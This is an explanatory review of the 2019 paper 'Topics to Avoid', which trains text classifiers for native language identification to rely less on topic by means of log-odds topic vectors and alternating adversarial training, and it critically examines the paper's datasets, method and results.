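# "Topics to Avoid" (Kumar, Wintner, Smith and Tsvetkov, 2019): training text classifiers to ignore topic

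## What problem does the paper address, and why does it test it on native language?

*Topics to Avoid* (2019) is a research paper on how to stop a text classifier from relying on a text's topic when it should judge how the text is written. Its authors are Sachin Kumar and Yulia Tsvetkov of Carnegie Mellon University, Shuly Wintner of the University of Haifa, and Noah A. Smith of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They published it in the proceedings of EMNLP-IJCNLP, a natural language processing conference held in Hong Kong in November 2019.

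A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Developers supply many texts with their correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those labels. In a neural classifier, an encoder turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers called the text's representation, and a second, smaller network computes a probability for each class from that vector. The second network can use any information in the representation, including information that the developers would prefer it to ignore.

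Training favours any feature that helps to predict the label. Some of these features are confounds, which correlate with the label in the training data but are not the kind of evidence the developers want the classifier to use. The usual test of a classifier does little to expose them. Developers hold back a random share of the labelled texts, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-back texts. These come from the same source as the training texts and contain the same confounds, so a classifier that relies on a confound scores well on both. The problem shows up only on texts from another source, where the correlation is weaker or absent.

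Kumar and colleagues point out that earlier methods for making a classifier ignore a confound required someone to name the confound in advance and record its value for every training text. This is feasible for an author's gender, if the data include it, but much less feasible for topic in a large collection of forum posts, where nobody has recorded which subjects happen to go with which class. They call such unlisted confounds latent, and set out to estimate them from the data and then "demote" them, which means reducing the classifier's reliance on them, though not necessarily to zero.

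### Native language identification

Kumar and colleagues tested this on native language identification, the task of predicting a writer's first language (L1) from text in a second language (L2), here English. *A Report on the 2017 Native Language Identification Shared Task* (Malmasi, Evanini and colleagues, 2017) traces the first study to 2001, when Laura Mayfield Tomokiyo and Rosie Jones used transcripts of speech. For written text, the usual starting point is work by Moshe Koppel and colleagues in 2005. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) credits them with first formalising the task as text classification. Koppel's group used student essays by speakers of Russian, Czech, Bulgarian, French and Spanish. Their accuracy was 80.2%, according to *Native Tongues, Lost and Found* (Tetreault, Blanchard and colleagues, 2012), which introduced a new essay collection for the task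 and tested classifiers on it.

The task has practical uses. Speakers of different languages make different mistakes in English, so a writing tutor that can detect a learner's first language can tailor its explanations, as Tetreault and colleagues suggest. Forensic linguists use native language as one clue when profiling the author of an anonymous text. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) lists cybercrime cases and plagiarism detection among the current applications.

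This all assumes that a first language leaves traces in a second, and there is good evidence that it does. Articles and prepositions are the classic case. Uluslu and colleagues cite an essay by a Hindi speaker containing "searches online method", with both the preposition and the article missing. Utami and Sasano found that Japanese, Chinese and Korean researchers used articles less often than others in abstracts from 2015 and earlier, which fits the lack of articles in those languages. A first language can also affect word choice. Rabinovich, Tsvetkov and Wintner (2018), in *Native Language Cognate Effects on Second Language Lexical Choice*, quote an Italian speaker who wrote "precedent evening", a near-literal rendering of *sera precedente*. They also counted 48 uses of the rare word "approbation" in English text by French speakers, against four or five in samples of equal size from Britain,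 Ireland and Canada. It can even affect spelling. Goldin, Rabinovich and Wintner (2018), in *Native Language Identification with User Generated Content*, found "bevore" and "unterstand" mainly among German speakers.

These signals are faint, and topic is a stronger one because people write about where they live. Goldin and colleagues give the example that "Paris" is more likely to appear in a text by a French author and "canal" in one by a Dutch author. Both words predict the label, but neither reflects how French or Dutch shapes a person's English. A training procedure cannot distinguish these topic words from the effects of a native language.

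The problem predates neural classifiers. Koppel's group used the International Corpus of Learner English, an essay collection whose topics are very unevenly spread. Tetreault and colleagues found that only Chinese students had answered a prompt about the advantages and disadvantages of credit cards. All of those essays contained a dollar sign, and almost no essays by speakers of other languages did, so a classifier could have identified those writers as Chinese from that symbol alone. Of the 366 Japanese essays they counted, 336 were on topics that no other language group had written about. High accuracy on such a collection is hard to interpret, because a classifier that identifies topics would also score well.

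### The Reddit posts and the TOEFL essays

Kumar and colleagues used two datasets, and these differ in how far anyone had tried to control topic.

The larger dataset, L2-Reddit, comes from the discussion site Reddit. Rabinovich and colleagues started with forums about Europe, where users can display a country tag beside their names, and gathered everything those users had posted anywhere on the site between 2005 and 2017. This gave them more than 250 million sentences from over 45,000 people. The country tag is an approximation of a user's native language, but apparently a decent one. Goldin and colleagues looked at a thread that invited people to comment in their native language, and of the 572 users they could check, 84% had written in the language their tag implied. They attributed many of the mismatches to errors by the language-detection software.

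The non-native Reddit users in this collection write English very well. On almost every measure of vocabulary and sentence structure that Rabinovich and colleagues computed, they scored above the most proficient group of test-taking learners and close to native speakers. A classifier therefore has fewer errors to use and is more likely to rely on topic.

Kumar and colleagues took the ten most frequent native languages from this collection, dropped posts of fewer than 50 words and balanced the classes. One of the ten is English, so for that class the classifier has to recognise native writing. They had about 260,000 posts for training and about 32,000 in each test set. They used posts from the Europe-related forums for training and in-domain testing, and posts from unrelated forums for out-of-domain testing. They sampled the in-domain test posts at random and do not report whether one person's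 posts could appear in both the training and the test set. If so, some of the in-domain accuracy may come from recognising individuals. Goldin and colleagues, working with the same collection, took care to run their out-of-domain test on users they had not trained on.

The second dataset, TOEFL17, consists of essays written in response to eight prompts on an English test for university applicants. It covers eleven languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Telugu and Turkish), with 1,000 training essays for each. Tetreault and colleagues designed the original version of this collection to spread the prompts as evenly as possible over the languages, to avoid another credit-card problem. The balance is imperfect because some languages had too few essays on some prompts. Classifiers trained on the data can also still depend on the prompts. In the 2017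 shared task, an open competition on this data, one team's accuracy fell considerably when it left certain prompts out of training. To test for this effect, Kumar and colleagues made eight versions of the data, removed a different prompt from each, and used the test essays on the missing prompt as the out-of-domain set.

The paper's figure for the size of this second test needs correcting. Kumar and colleagues evaluate on the development set, which the organisers released for tuning systems, and say it has 1,100 essays per language. Malmasi and colleagues, who organised the competition, report 1,100 essays in total, or 100 per language. By the organisers' count, a held-out prompt has about 138 test essays on average, or twelve to thirteen per language, and one percentage point of accuracy over all eight prompts is about eleven essays. Small differences between models on TOEFL17 therefore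 deserve less weight than the paper's figure suggests.

### What an ordinary classifier learned on Reddit

Kumar and colleagues first trained a standard neural classifier on the Reddit posts to see how bad the problem was. They call it NO-ADV because it lacks the adversary, a second network that their method adds. The classifier's encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a common choice in 2019, which reads a text word by word in both directions.

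NO-ADV labelled 52.5% of the in-domain posts correctly, but only 25.7% of posts from other forums. Guessing among ten balanced classes would give 10%.

Kumar and colleagues read this drop as a sign that the classifier had learned topical features. The drop suggests this but doesn't prove it, because accuracy can fall on new forums for other reasons. Goldin and colleagues had already measured such a drop on 23 languages, with longer stretches of text and a simpler classifier. With features that carry content, such as frequent words and letter sequences, their accuracy fell from 70% in-domain to 36% out-of-domain. But accuracy also fell, from 22% to 15%, with features chosen to be free of content (function words such as "the" and "of", sequences of parts of speech, and sentence length). People presumably write differently in a thread on European politics than in one on video games, and that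 alone lowers accuracy somewhat.

Kumar and colleagues got more telling evidence from a second experiment, in which they removed the suspected words. They first ranked words by log-odds score, which measures how much more strongly a word goes with one class than with the others. Rabinovich and colleagues had used the same measure a year earlier to remove country-specific words, such as "hockey" for Canada, from their study of vocabulary. The top words in each list are tied to the country where the language is spoken. For Finnish they include "helsinki", "sauna" and "nokia"; for Greek, "syriza" (a political party), "macedonia" and "athens"; for Dutch, "amsterdam", "wilders" and "bike"; for French, "sarkozy" and "macron".

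They then replaced each of the highest-ranking words in the test posts with a placeholder and reran the NO-ADV classifier without retraining it.

| Top-ranked words masked | In-domain accuracy (%) | Out-of-domain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| 20 | 32.8 | 21.0 |
| 50 | 31.6 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 19.7 |
| 200 | 28.5 | 18.7 |

Masking only the top 20 words lowered the classifier's score by almost 20 points in-domain and by fewer than 5 out-of-domain. (Kumar and colleagues do not specify whether they mean 20 words per language or 20 overall, but their description of the ranking suggests 20 per language.) The smaller drop out-of-domain is what one would expect if the classifier relied heavily on topic words, since posts in unrelated forums seldom mention Helsinki or Syriza. The gap between the two test sets shrank from about 27 points to about 12.

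Kumar and colleagues conclude that the classifier is "primarily learning topical correlations". That is roughly right, though the split is more even than "primarily" suggests. In-domain, NO-ADV scored 42.5 points above chance, and masking 200 words removed 24 of those points, a little more than half. Some of the remaining 18.5 may still be topic, carried by words further down the lists, and some may be style. The test may also overstate the role of topic, for two reasons. First, NO-ADV had not trained on posts with these words masked, so gaps in a sentence could lower its accuracy whatever the missing words were. Masking equally common words with no topical content would have shown how large that effect is, but Kumar and colleagues report no such control. Second, the lists are not purely topical. The German one includes "also", which in German means "so" or "therefore" and could well be a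 trace of the writer's first language, and the Polish one includes "imho", internet shorthand for "in my humble opinion". The main finding still holds, because a drop this large from masking so few words, most of them place names, nationalities and politicians, is hard to explain without topic.

### Robustness and fairness

*Demoting Spurious Confounds in Text Classification*, a summary by Tsvetkov's research group, Tsvetshop, gives two separate reasons to care about this: relying on superficial patterns lowers accuracy on new kinds of data, and it can introduce harmful biases.

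The first is robustness, and it is the one Kumar and colleagues measure. A forensic linguist with an anonymous threat, or a tutor with a student's essay on an unfamiliar subject, needs a classifier that works on text from outside the forums or prompts it was trained on. Out-of-domain accuracy measures this directly, though only partially.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that relying on topic can make a classifier unfair. They cite a 2018 study by Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad, which they summarise as showing that sentiment-analysis systems amplified the intensity ratings of posts by women. They also cite a 2017 study by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues of image-labelling systems that had learned stereotypes from their training data (women cook, men fix taps) and relied on them when uncertain. Fairness matters for their own task because native language often goes together with ethnicity.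 In one of their examples, NO-ADV attributed a post about Polish history to a Polish speaker, probably because it mentioned Poland, but the label in the data was Swedish. They argue that such errors are especially harmful when a system predicts people's demographic attributes, citing 2016 work by Moritz Hardt and colleagues on equal treatment in machine learning.

The concern about fairness is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it. Kumar and colleagues report overall accuracy but no fairness metric, such as a comparison of error rates between language groups. A classifier could do better on new forums while still misjudging Romanian speakers far more often than French ones. Better accuracy can also work against fairness, because a classifier that reliably identifies native language from style is more useful for profiling people who never disclosed theirs. Uluslu and colleagues acknowledge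 that this kind of authorship analysis poses risks to privacy and security, and they advise against using their own work in forensics or in policing academic integrity without extensive further safeguards.

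## How does the method find topical cues and train the classifier to ignore them?

Kumar and colleagues first use the words and labels of the training texts to compute a topic vector for each text, which measures how strongly its words are associated with each native language. They then train the encoder so that the adversary cannot predict this vector from the encoder's representation of the text. They use the vectors and the adversary only during training, and classify new posts with just the encoder and the classifier.

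### Estimating topic from word counts

The topic vector starts from the log-odds score, which comes from political science. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that best separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on a given subject. When they compared plain frequencies in speeches on abortion, they got lists full of common words such as "to" and "the", while ratios of frequencies gave them odd words such as "bankruptcy". Both lists come from chance variation, which produces large absolute differences for common words and large ratios for rare ones.

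Their score for word $w$ in class $i$ compares the odds of the word in that class with its odds in the whole collection:

$$\delta_w^{(i)} = \log\frac{y_w^{(i)}+\alpha_w^{(i)}}{n^{(i)}+\alpha_0^{(i)}-y_w^{(i)}-\alpha_w^{(i)}} \;-\; \log\frac{y_w+\alpha_w}{n+\alpha_0-y_w-\alpha_w}$$

Here $y_w^{(i)}$ is the number of times the word occurs in class $i$, and $n^{(i)}$ is the total number of words in that class. The same symbols without a superscript refer to the whole collection. The $\alpha$ terms are a Dirichlet prior, and $\alpha_0$ is their sum. The prior acts like extra occurrences of each word, so a word that never appears in one class doesn't get an infinite score. Monroe and colleagues then divide the result by its standard error to get a z-score. The standard error is roughly the square root of $1/(y_w^{(i)}+\alpha_w^{(i)}) + 1/(y_w+\alpha_w)$, which is large for rare words. When they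 also set the prior in proportion to each word's general frequency, "the", "of" and "be" dropped out of the Republican list, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced them.

Kumar and colleagues turn these scores, which they write $lo(w,y)$ for word $w$ and label $y$, into probabilities. They pass each score through the sigmoid function $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1 over the vocabulary:

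$$p(w\mid y) = \frac{\sigma(lo(w,y))}{\sum_{w'}\sigma(lo(w',y))}$$

For a text $x$ with words $w_1,\dots,w_n$, they multiply the probabilities of its words:

$$p(y\mid x) \propto p(y)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid y)$$

When the classes are balanced, $p(y)$ is the same for every label and drops out. The values of $p(y\mid x)$ for all labels, rescaled to sum to 1, form the topic vector $t$. It has one entry per native language, so each "topic" is what native speakers of one language, such as Swedish, write about.

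To illustrate the arithmetic with an invented example, suppose the vocabulary has three words and there are two classes, Swedish and Greek. Each word's score for one class is the negative of its score for the other.

| Word | Score for Swedish | Sigmoid of that score | Probability given Swedish | Probability given Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweden | 4 | 0.982 | 0.655 | 0.012 |
| greece | −4 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.655 |
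| the | 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

For the text "the the sweden", the product is 0.333 × 0.333 × 0.655 ≈ 0.073 for Swedish and about 0.0013 for Greek. The topic vector is therefore about (0.98, 0.02). The difference comes entirely from "sweden", because "the" contributes equally to both products.

The formula treats each word as independent evidence, so a few words associated with the same language can quickly push that language's entry close to 1. A second "sweden" would raise the Swedish entry from 0.98 to 0.9997. Posts in the Reddit data have at least 50 words, so many of the real vectors may put nearly all their weight on one language, though Kumar and colleagues do not report how concentrated the vectors are.

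The formula also has no cut-off between topical words and the rest, so if one group writes "the" slightly less often than the others, that difference enters the vector too. The paper does not specify whether the scores are raw ratios or z-scores. They are probably z-scores, because the German list includes "also", a word so common in every class that its raw ratio must be small. Z-scores would make the problem worse because they grow with the amount of data. Over 260,000 posts, a small but steady difference in the use of "the" can produce a high score. The topic vector therefore probably contains some of the stylistic evidence that the classifier needs.

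The obvious alternative was latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method for discovering topics in a collection of documents. LDA treats each document as a mixture of a fixed number of topics and each topic as a distribution over words, and it doesn't use the labels. Kumar and colleagues give two reasons for preferring their log-odds vectors. First, LDA topics are known to be poor features for classification, which suggests that they miss some topical information. Second, they can capture things other than topic, including useful traces of a native language. The second objection also applies to the log-odds vectors, as explained above. The first is more convincing, because a score computed from the labels will pick out the words a classifier is most likely to exploit. A baseline version with 50 LDA topics did somewhat worse in their tests.

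Landeiro, Tran and Culotta (2019) had already combined the discovery of unlisted confounds with adversarial training. In *Discovering and Controlling for Latent Confounds in Text Classification*, presented in May 2019, they used a neural topic model to look for topics whose presence differs between the training and test data, then trained a classifier to be invariant to them. They reported results competitive with those for confounds known in advance. *Topics to Avoid* came six months later and does not cite this work. The earlier paper qualifies its claim to have introduced a way of handling latent confounds. However, the earlier method needs texts from the setting where the classifier will be used, whereas log-odds vectors need only the labelled training set, which is an advantage when the new setting is unknown.

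### Training in alternation

Training involves three networks: the encoder $h$, the classifier $c$ and the adversary $adv$. The classifier and the adversary have the same design, with one hidden layer of 256 units, so neither has an advantage in size.

Two loss functions, which training makes as small as possible, pull the representation in different directions. The adversary's loss is

$$\min_{adv}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} CE\big(adv(h(x_i)),\,t_i\big)$$

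and the loss for the encoder and classifier is

$$\min_{c,h}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} CE\big(c(h(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+CE\big(adv(h(x_i)),\,\mathbb{U}_K\big)$$

$CE$ is cross-entropy, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from a target. $\mathbb{U}_K$ is the uniform distribution over the $K$ topics, or 0.1 for each of ten languages. The adversary learns to predict the true topic vector. The encoder learns to produce a representation from which the classifier predicts the correct label and the adversary outputs the uniform distribution.

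Kumar and colleagues optimise these losses in turn:

1. They train the encoder and classifier on the label alone until performance levels off. At this point the representation is full of topic, as the NO-ADV results showed.
2. They freeze the encoder and classifier and train an adversary to predict the topic vectors ("topic training").
3. They freeze the adversary and train the encoder and classifier on the second loss ("topic forgetting").
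4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds chosen on validation data.

The paper's text is clear that the whole cycle repeats. However, its pseudo-code closes the outer loop immediately after creating a new adversary, so anyone who followed it literally would run steps 2 and 3 only once.

The more common approach at the time was gradient reversal, which updates everything in a single step. Training adjusts a network using gradients, which give the change to each internal number that would reduce the loss. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation through unchanged, but multiplies the gradient coming back from the adversary by $-\lambda$. The adversary gets better at predicting the confound, while the encoder changes to make that prediction worse. The value of $\lambda$ controls how strongly the encoder is pushed in that direction.

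One difference is that gradient reversal rewards the encoder whenever the adversary is wrong, even confidently wrong. But an adversary that gets a yes-or-no question wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that gets it right 90% of the time, since one can flip its answers. A uniform target avoids this problem because it doesn't reward confident errors. Coavoux and colleagues (2018), whose method Kumar and colleagues describe as the closest to theirs, also trained in alternation, but with a single adversary and a loss that favoured the wrong answer on yes-or-no attributes.

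Kumar and colleagues found gradient reversal unstable and very sensitive to its settings. They suggest it works better for categories such as gender than for continuous targets such as a topic vector. It was far less accurate than their own method, but they report only one value of $\lambda$, 0.2, and a more thorough search might have narrowed the gap.

### Why one adversary was not enough

Alternating topic training with topic forgetting did not work on its own. After each round of forgetting, the adversary's output was uniform, as intended, but in the next round of topic training the adversary learned to predict the topic vectors accurately again. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the encoder had kept the topical information in a different form. As evidence, they note that the most influential words were the same after topic forgetting as after pretraining.

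A frozen adversary uses the representation in one fixed way, so the encoder can satisfy the adversarial part of the loss by moving the topical information to a part of the vector that the adversary doesn't use. This doesn't harm the classifier's performance, because the classifier is still in training and can adapt.

To fix this, they keep a pool of adversaries. In each round they train a new one from scratch, add it to the pool and freeze it. During topic forgetting, they draw one adversary at random from the pool for every batch of texts. So even if the latest adversary can't predict the topic from an encoding, an older one still might. They took the idea from experience replay in reinforcement learning, in which a system keeps training on stored past experience alongside the new.

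How much security a pool provides is uncertain. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) had shown that an adversary can fail to detect an attribute that the encoder still reveals. Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets for tasks such as predicting sentiment, and used gradient reversal to try to remove the author's race (approximated from dialect and location), gender or age. They then froze the encoder and trained an external attacker, a new network with the same design as the adversary, to recover the attribute. When the task was sentiment and the attribute was race, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 49.0%, about chance, but the attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

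They also tried several adversaries at once. The table gives their results for sentiment and race, both on balanced data and on data where they made race correlate with sentiment. They always trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, so it could not do well by guessing race from sentiment.

| Adversaries | Attacker, balanced data (%) | Sentiment accuracy, balanced data (%) | Attacker, correlated data (%) | Sentiment accuracy, correlated data (%) |
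|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 73.5 | 79.5 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 60.6 | 76.8 |
| 2 | 57.4 | 62.4 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| 3 | 56.5 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 54.8 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 71.5 |

Five adversaries removed a little more than one did, but two or three did worse than one, and with ten the encoder could not learn the main task. No setting brought the attacker's accuracy down to 50%. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on adversarial training to make a representation invariant.

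In Elazar and Goldberg's ensemble, all the adversaries start together from different random values and train alongside the encoder, whereas *Topics to Avoid* adds its adversaries one by one and trains each on the representation as it stands after the previous round. Adding them in sequence targets re-encoding more directly. Elazar and Goldberg also tried restarting a single adversary at intervals, which didn't help, but a restarted adversary replaces the old one, so the encoder can return to an earlier encoding. Their results therefore don't rule out a pool, but they show that a uniform output from the adversaries in training is weak evidence that the information has been removed. Kumar and colleagues report no test with an external attacker.

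### Removing topic without removing the label

A more basic problem would remain even if the adversarial training worked perfectly. The topic vector uses the same formula as a naive Bayes classifier, which predicts a label from word counts, so the vector is itself a guess at the writer's native language. If that guess is at all accurate, a representation that predicts the native language must also predict the vector to some degree.

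Suppose there are two balanced classes, Swedish and Greek, and the topic vectors average (0.8, 0.2) for Swedish writers and (0.2, 0.8) for Greek ones. An ideal representation would hold only the label, but the adversary could still use it to output the average topic vector for each class. Its cross-entropy would then be 0.50 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), against 0.69 for a uniform guess. To keep the adversary from beating a uniform guess, the encoder would have to discard the label as well.

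The conflict is milder when the classifier is less accurate. If the label can be predicted from the representation with only 75% accuracy, and the errors are unrelated to topic, the adversary's lowest possible cross-entropy rises to about 0.65. On Reddit, where accuracy is modest, the label alone may not help the adversary much. Even so, part of what Kumar and colleagues interpreted as topic returning after each round could have been the adversary relearning the label.

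Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) examined this situation in general in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. (This Kumar is Abhinav Kumar of Microsoft Research.) One of their tasks was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, in data where contradictions often contain words such as "no" and "never". They tried to remove the negation cue adversarially and varied how often it agreed with the label. The accuracy of the network predicting negation levelled off in line with the correlation instead of falling to 50%. They point out that this would happen even after perfect removal, because the label itself predicts the cue. The same accuracy could also occur if removal had failed, so it doesn't show whether the cue was removed.

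They also proved that, in a simplified case with linear networks and neatly separated features, there is always a representation that depends on the confound, leaves the adversary exactly as inaccurate as a confound-free representation would, and separates the main classes by a wider margin. With some further assumptions about the hardest examples, the combined adversarial loss is lower for the representation that depends on the confound. In their experiments on tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the classifier's reliance on the author's gender or race. The proof doesn't apply directly to *Topics to Avoid*, which trains its encoder from scratch and uses a pool of adversaries, but its training creates the same incentive to keep the confound.

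There may be a better target for training. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) asked what pattern a classifier's predictions should show if changing an irrelevant property of the text, such as its topic, would leave them unchanged. The answer depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. When the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and the correlation between the label and the irrelevant property comes from a common cause, predictions should be independent of that property overall. When the label causes the text, they should be independent of it only among texts with the same label. Native language identification is of this second kind, since a writer's first language shapes the text. Among Swedish writers, those who mention Sweden should be no more likely to be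 labeled Swedish than those who don't. But predictions may well correlate with topic across the whole collection, because Swedes write about Sweden more often.

Kumar and colleagues push the adversary towards the same uniform output for every text, which corresponds to overall independence. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong kind of independence may fail to produce the desired invariance or may discard more information than necessary. They tested this on Amazon reviews in which they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. When they enforced independence within each label, switching the signal changed 1.4% of predictions. The best result for overall independence was 2.8%, with a large loss of accuracy. In the toy example, enforcing independence within each label would mean replacing the uniform target with each class's average, (0.8, 0.2) for Swedish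 texts and (0.2, 0.8) for Greek ones. The adversary could then learn the label but nothing more about topic. Kumar and colleagues do not report trying this.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no set of independence conditions, even of the right kind, limits how often predictions would change if the irrelevant property changed. For example, if changing the topic flipped half the predictions from Swedish to Greek and the other half from Greek to Swedish, topic and prediction could look unrelated in the data even though every prediction depended on topic.

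The method is best defended as a compromise between predicting the label and removing information about the confound. The encoder's loss is a sum, so training can keep information that predicts the label even if this adds some penalty from the adversary. The abstract of "Topics to Avoid" makes only the modest claim that the representation is "less prone to using information about the confound", although elsewhere the paper describes representations that are "invariant" to it.

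That penalty is also larger for topic than for style. Suppose that half the Swedish writers' texts mention Sweden and have the vector (0.98, 0.02), while the other half have (0.62, 0.38), which again averages (0.8, 0.2), and that the Greek texts mirror this. If the representation reveals only the label, the adversary term in the encoder's loss is about 0.92. If it also reveals which texts mention Sweden, the term rises to about 1.34. The minimum is 0.69, when the adversary's output is uniform. If the encoder can find the label through style, training therefore favors dropping the topic words, even though the term cannot reach its minimum unless the representation loses the label.

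Later research on a simpler problem supports the view that some compromise is unavoidable. Many researchers have turned from adversaries to linear erasure, which removes selected directions from a finished representation so that no linear classifier can recover the concept. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed a version that exactly preserves the covariance between the representation and the label. But they proved that if a linear classifier is then retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), every method that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions. The effect on the main task then depends only on which directions are removed. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if the concept must be hidden from every possible attacker, the erased representation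 can keep at most the information that remains in the original once the concept is known. When the concept predicts the label well, that remainder contains little information about the label.

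## Did the classifier stop relying on topic, and did it generalise better?

Kumar and colleagues call their complete model ALT-LO, for alternating training with log-odds topic vectors. They compared it with four other ways of keeping a classifier away from topic:

- LR is logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the content-free features that Goldin and colleagues had used on the same Reddit collection.
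- LO-TOP-K masks the K words with the highest log-odds scores in both the training and the test texts, then trains the ordinary neural classifier with no adversary.
- GR-LO uses the log-odds topic vectors, but trains against them with gradient reversal.
- ALT-LDA uses the same alternating training as ALT-LO, but with 50 LDA topics in place of the log-odds vectors.

"Topics to Avoid" claims in its abstract that its model "generalizes better", and Tsvetshop repeats the claim in its summary. If the claim is right, ALT-LO should beat NO-ADV, the ordinary classifier, on texts from outside the training domain. It does so by a small margin on the TOEFL essays, but not on Reddit.

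### Results on the TOEFL essays

| Model | In-domain accuracy (%) | Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO-ADV | 62.0 | 58.3 | 3.7 |
| ALT-LO | 61.9 | 60.4 | 1.5 |
| ALT-LDA | 59.1 | 50.1 | 9.0 |
| LR | 55.3 | 50.9 | 4.4 |
| GR-LO | 12.7 | 13.6 | −0.9 |

On prompts missing from the training data, ALT-LO scored 2.1 points higher than NO-ADV. Kumar and colleagues had expected better generalisation to lower in-domain accuracy and write that they observed this, but the drop was only 0.1 points, or about one essay.

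The gain is about 23 essays out of 1,100. Whether that could be luck depends on how many essays only one of the two models got right, which Kumar and colleagues don't report. McNemar's test, which Malmasi and colleagues used to rank the systems in the 2017 competition, is based only on those essays. If there were 221, split 122 to 99, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. If there were 111, split 67 to 44, it would arise about one time in thirty.

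There was also little to fix on this dataset, since NO-ADV lost only 3.7 points on unseen prompts, compared with almost 27 on unseen Reddit forums. ALT-LO reduced the loss to 1.5 points. LR lost 4.4 points although its features contain no content, so a drop of this size can occur without any reliance on topic words. ALT-LDA, which demotes LDA topics, lost 9 points and finished well below NO-ADV.

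Holding out a prompt doesn't remove every topical cue either. In *The Power of Character N-grams in Native Language Identification*, Kulmizev, Blankers and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier on sequences of up to nine characters from the same essays. Its most informative features came from passages in which writers discuss their own country, such as Japanese writers discussing Japan. A Japanese student can mention Japan when answering many different prompts, so a classifier that relies on country names may do well on a prompt it wasn't trained on.

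The test measures reliance on words tied to particular prompts, and these words can be informative too. Kulmizev and colleagues give "tourist" as the top keyword of one prompt. Only 12 of the 1,100 Italian essays in the training and development sets answered that prompt, compared with 157 of the Spanish ones, so "tourist" is evidence against Italian. When they masked 100 such prompt words, their accuracy fell by about 2%.

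Their classifier scored about 84% on the development set, more than 20 points above NO-ADV. The conditions differ slightly, because Kumar and colleagues removed one prompt at a time from the training data, but this difference probably explains little of the gap. ALT-LO therefore improved on a weak classifier, and a strong one might not benefit in the same way.

### Results on Reddit

| Model | In-domain accuracy (%) | Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
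|---|---|---|---|
| NO-ADV | 52.5 | 25.7 | 26.8 |
| ALT-LO | 48.8 | 22.9 | 25.9 |
| ALT-LDA | 46.2 | 21.9 | 24.3 |
| LO-TOP-20 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 16.8 |
| GR-LO | 22.5 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| LR | 21.2 | 18.5 | 2.7 |

On posts from other forums, ALT-LO scored 2.8 points lower than NO-ADV, the ordinary classifier. That is roughly 900 of the 32,000 test posts, too many to explain by chance in sampling the posts. No model in the paper did better than NO-ADV on these forums. This is easy to miss because the NO-ADV figures appear in the opening experiment and the ALT-LO figures in a later table, where Kumar and colleagues compare them only with GR-LO and ALT-LDA.

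ALT-LO also did little to narrow the gap between the two test sets. Accuracy fell by 26.8 points from one to the other with NO-ADV, and by 25.9 points with ALT-LO.

One defence of the method is that topic is still useful in the other forums, and there is some evidence for this. Goldin and colleagues listed the forums where users from each country were most active, and many were about a specific country. If Kumar and colleagues separated the domains in the same way, a Finn's posts in a forum about Finland would count as out-of-domain, though they are quite likely to mention Helsinki. Masking NO-ADV's top 20 words lowered its score outside the training forums by 4.7 points, which also suggests that topic is useful there. A classifier that ignores such words will get some posts wrong that NO-ADV gets right.

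This is probably part of what happened, but it doesn't support the claim of better generalisation. A forensic linguist might well prefer a classifier that relies less on topic, even at some cost in accuracy, but that is a separate advantage. And if topic also helps on the out-of-domain posts, accuracy on them can't show which classifier learned more about style. Posts with a neutral or misleading topic would be a better test. The closest test in the paper uses out-of-domain posts with the topical words masked, and ALT-LO does score higher there, by 21.6% to 21.0% with 20 words masked and by 20.4% to 18.7% with 200.

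### Masking the topical words

Kumar and colleagues ran the same masking test on ALT-LO as on NO-ADV, masking words in the test posts without retraining the classifier. The table also shows the results for LO-TOP-K, which they trained on masked posts.

| Top-ranked words masked | ALT-LO, in-domain (%) | LO-TOP-K, in-domain (%) | ALT-LO, out-of-domain (%) | LO-TOP-K, out-of-domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
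| 20 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 21.5 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 200 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 20.4 | 20.8 |

With 20 words masked, ALT-LO's in-domain accuracy fell by 10.1 points, about half of NO-ADV's 19.7-point drop. This is the best evidence in the paper that the training worked as intended. Kumar and colleagues say it confirms that ALT-LO "is not learning topical features", but that claim is too strong, because a ten-point drop from masking so few words is still large. With 200 words masked, ALT-LO lost 44% of its margin over chance, compared with 56% for NO-ADV.

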